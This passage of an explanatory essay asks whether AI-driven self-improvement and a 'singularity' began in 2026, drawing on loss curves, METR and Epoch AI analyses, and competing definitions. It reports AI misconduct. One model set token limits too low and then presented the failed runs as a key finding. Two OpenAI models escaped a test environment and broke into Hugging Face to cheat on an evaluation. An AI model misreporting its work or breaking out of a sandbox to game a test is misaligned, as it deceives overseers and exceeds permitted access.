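| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Small improvements in a model's predictions can evidently accompany large changes in what it can do, but nobody can tell from the improvements in advance which changes will occur. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (prediction error).

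METR, an organization that tests AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) puts the break between them in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast, although the usual scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. At the new rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to Pachocki's window in five or six months, compared with about three years or more at the old rate.

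Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of advances like the one in mathematics could conceivably happen in pretraining as soon as 2027. If AI produced most of those advances, that would be Good's loop in operation.

### Feedback, or two years of catching up?

A steeper line is not enough to show that AI is speeding up its own development, because a company that hires more people or buys more chips will also make faster progress, and OpenAI did both. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation instead of dates on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from larger training runs.

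A mundane explanation also fits the dates well. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply a backlog of ordinary human ideas to unused computing power. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but thinks other explanations should have to improve on it.

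The figures before 2026 look more like jumps than a slow trend. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as METR's slow line falls over the whole period up to the break. It then barely changed. Zvi Mowshowitz notes on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. He also reports that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks Ord is probably wrong, but OpenAI concedes that its sample of held-back code is small.

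AI improved greatly during those flat years. Loss misses much of that progress, mainly the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time, and warned that a limit based on loss alone would miss reinforcement learning.

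Broader measures of AI ability also show a speed-up, but it is smaller and began earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and tested how well each curve predicted later models. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures. The best overall fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. A hyperbola was also tested and did not fit best, although several accelerating curves did well on individual measures. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

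You'd expect a good invention, in this case training models to reason, to change the trend once, from one straight line to another, whereas self-reinforcing progress should keep bending the line. In the growth equation, such an invention raises g but need not raise a.

The blogger nostalgebraist makes this objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, by comparing the records of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, before coding agents were good enough to explain it. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, and many people credited coding agents. Yet neither company has clearly sped up a second time. Anthropic may have started large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. 虎嗅网 reports that METR estimated Anthropic's recent progress at 1.9 times its past trend, while allowing for explanations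 other than help from AI.

So the broader indexes show no change comparable to the sevenfold one in OpenAI's loss. On December 5, METR tentatively suggested that models may differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better answers, as Techkoll summarized in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model that predicts text better but gains less from thinking at length could show a great advance in loss but an ordinary one on the broader indexes.

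There is good evidence that AI development has sped up, but only weak evidence that AI caused it. AI assistance must have contributed something, given how much OpenAI and Anthropic use it. To estimate r, researchers would need data on the growth of effort, computing and capability, and the companies have published only some of it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's staff also find the relevant abilities increasingly hard to test.

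### Where the models fall short as researchers

The explosion Eth and Davidson describe starts when AI can do all the research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested how close AI is to that point by giving models the work of Epoch AI's own staff, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results as they would grade an employee's. In October the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

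While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A junior researcher might also set the limit too low, but a supervisor would expect her to notice the mistake before writing up the results.

The next round, a month later, tested six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

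That last weakness matters most for a self-improvement loop, because a system that can't recognize better work can't reliably choose between two designs for its successor. Some AI research has results that can be measured objectively, such as how fast a program runs, and the models can be very useful there. But research also requires deciding which experiments are worth the computing power, and the models are still poor at that.

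An AI that scores 82% may be able to do less than 82% of the job, because Hong and colleagues warn that the models may be meeting the easier requirements. Even if AI did four fifths of the work instantly, people would still have to do the remaining fifth, so research could go at most five times as fast, which would be a huge speed-up but not an intelligence explosion.

The gap could close soon. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model improved by 17 percentage points in about a month, while OpenAI's did not improve.

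### What the three writers would have expected

Kurzweil would have expected machines to help design better machines and spending to rise as this happened. He would not have expected the loss curve to stay nearly flat for almost three years and then fall sharply. But the wider history fits his view well. OpenAI provides a good small example of one paradigm taking over from another. When gains from pretraining stopped there, reasoning training replaced them with almost no pause, and pretraining later recovered.

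The jumps in OpenAI's record fit Kaku's claim that basic advances come in bursts better than they fit any smooth curve. But his timetable has held up poorly, and so has his doubt about whether a machine could build a smarter one. A model that helps train its successor does part of that work, and people do the rest.

Heylighen uses a fixed-point argument to predict that gains from self-improvement will shrink. Nothing in 2026 tests this cleanly, because every round of improvement also involved people, new data and new chips. He could take their involvement as support for his view, since he never expected a machine to improve itself in isolation.

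### Inside a few companies, or across the network?

Good imagined a series of machines, each designing a better one. In 2026, people and AI agents design new models, mostly inside a few companies that guard their methods, so ideas circulate less freely than they would in Heylighen's shared medium. Pachocki admits that publishing the loss figures gives competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands.

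Techniques still spread between labs. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic matched OpenAI's speed-up from reasoning training about a year later and then overtook it. This somewhat supports Heylighen's argument that no single system can keep a lead, although a year is a long time if progress doubles every few months.

Other parts of the loop lie outside the companies. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of one year's methods and one year's public data set from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 5.5 doublings, and nearly two thirds of those doublings came from data. Most of the text in the data sets came from people on the web. A machine that redesigned only its own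 network would therefore be working on the smaller source of progress.

This doesn't guarantee people a permanent role. The improvement came partly from better ways of extracting and filtering text, which AI can learn to do. The models were also tiny by commercial standards, and the study covers only pretraining.

Where the feedback happens depends on the dispute over computing bottlenecks. If AI researchers can make up for scarce chips by thinking harder, an intelligence explosion could happen inside one company's data centers, as Good supposed. If they can't, every round of improvement has to wait for chip factories, power stations and investors, and the loop runs through much of the world economy. Heylighen would then be right about where the feedback is. But it wouldn't follow that connecting more people to the network would speed it up, or that the network is a mind, since a chip shortage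 can make a factory indispensable without making it intelligent.

### Has the singularity begun?

Sam Altman said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity." Days before, two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. On October 17, Clark told the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. Altman, Clark and their critics each mean something different by the term.

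| Who | What "singularity" means |
|---|---|
| Altman | a gradual transformation in which ever greater abilities become routine |
| Clark | AI drives science and technology so fast that people struggle to keep up |
| Brian Jackson, a technology analyst | people lose control of AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself |
| Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, University of Sydney | machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself |

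Altman set out his version of the singularity in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, each new ability can then serve as another sign that the change has arrived. The claim is easy to defend but nearly empty, because only a halt in progress would count against it. Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Hugging Face incident fell short of his own standard. The models were pursuing a task that people had set, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

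Clark quotes Vinge and starts from the same problem as Bloom and colleagues, which is that for half a century most countries have needed more and more researchers to keep producing new ideas. He thinks AI can reverse this, and cites AI's results in mathematics, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and models that operate laboratory equipment. These examples show that AI can contribute to frontier research in several sciences. For science as a whole, however, he only predicts that progress will speed up "in the coming years". By his definition, mathematics has the strongest case for having reached the singularity, and most other fields have not yet shown signs of it.

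Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, deny that today's systems meet either half of their definition. A language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed while people use it, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. To make a smarter model, people have to curate data and start another training run. Riemer and Peter also deny that AI exceeds human intelligence, because they don't think the two can be ranked on a single scale. They argue that human intelligence belongs to a body with needs, and that AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others.

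The objection about fixed weights is weaker than it sounds, because Good's machine only had to design a better successor, not rewrite itself while running. A model with fixed weights can write the code and prepare the data for the next model. An intelligence explosion also doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, because being good at AI research would be enough.

Riemer and Peter's point about who starts the training runs is much stronger. Kaplan writes that the industry must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", which suggests that it still has that oversight. By Riemer and Peter's definition, the singularity has not begun.

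They credit that definition to Vinge, but it covers only part of what he described. In one of his four routes to the singularity, a large network and its users together become superhumanly intelligent. People could still start every training run on that route, and the question would be how much more the whole system could do than the people in it could do alone.
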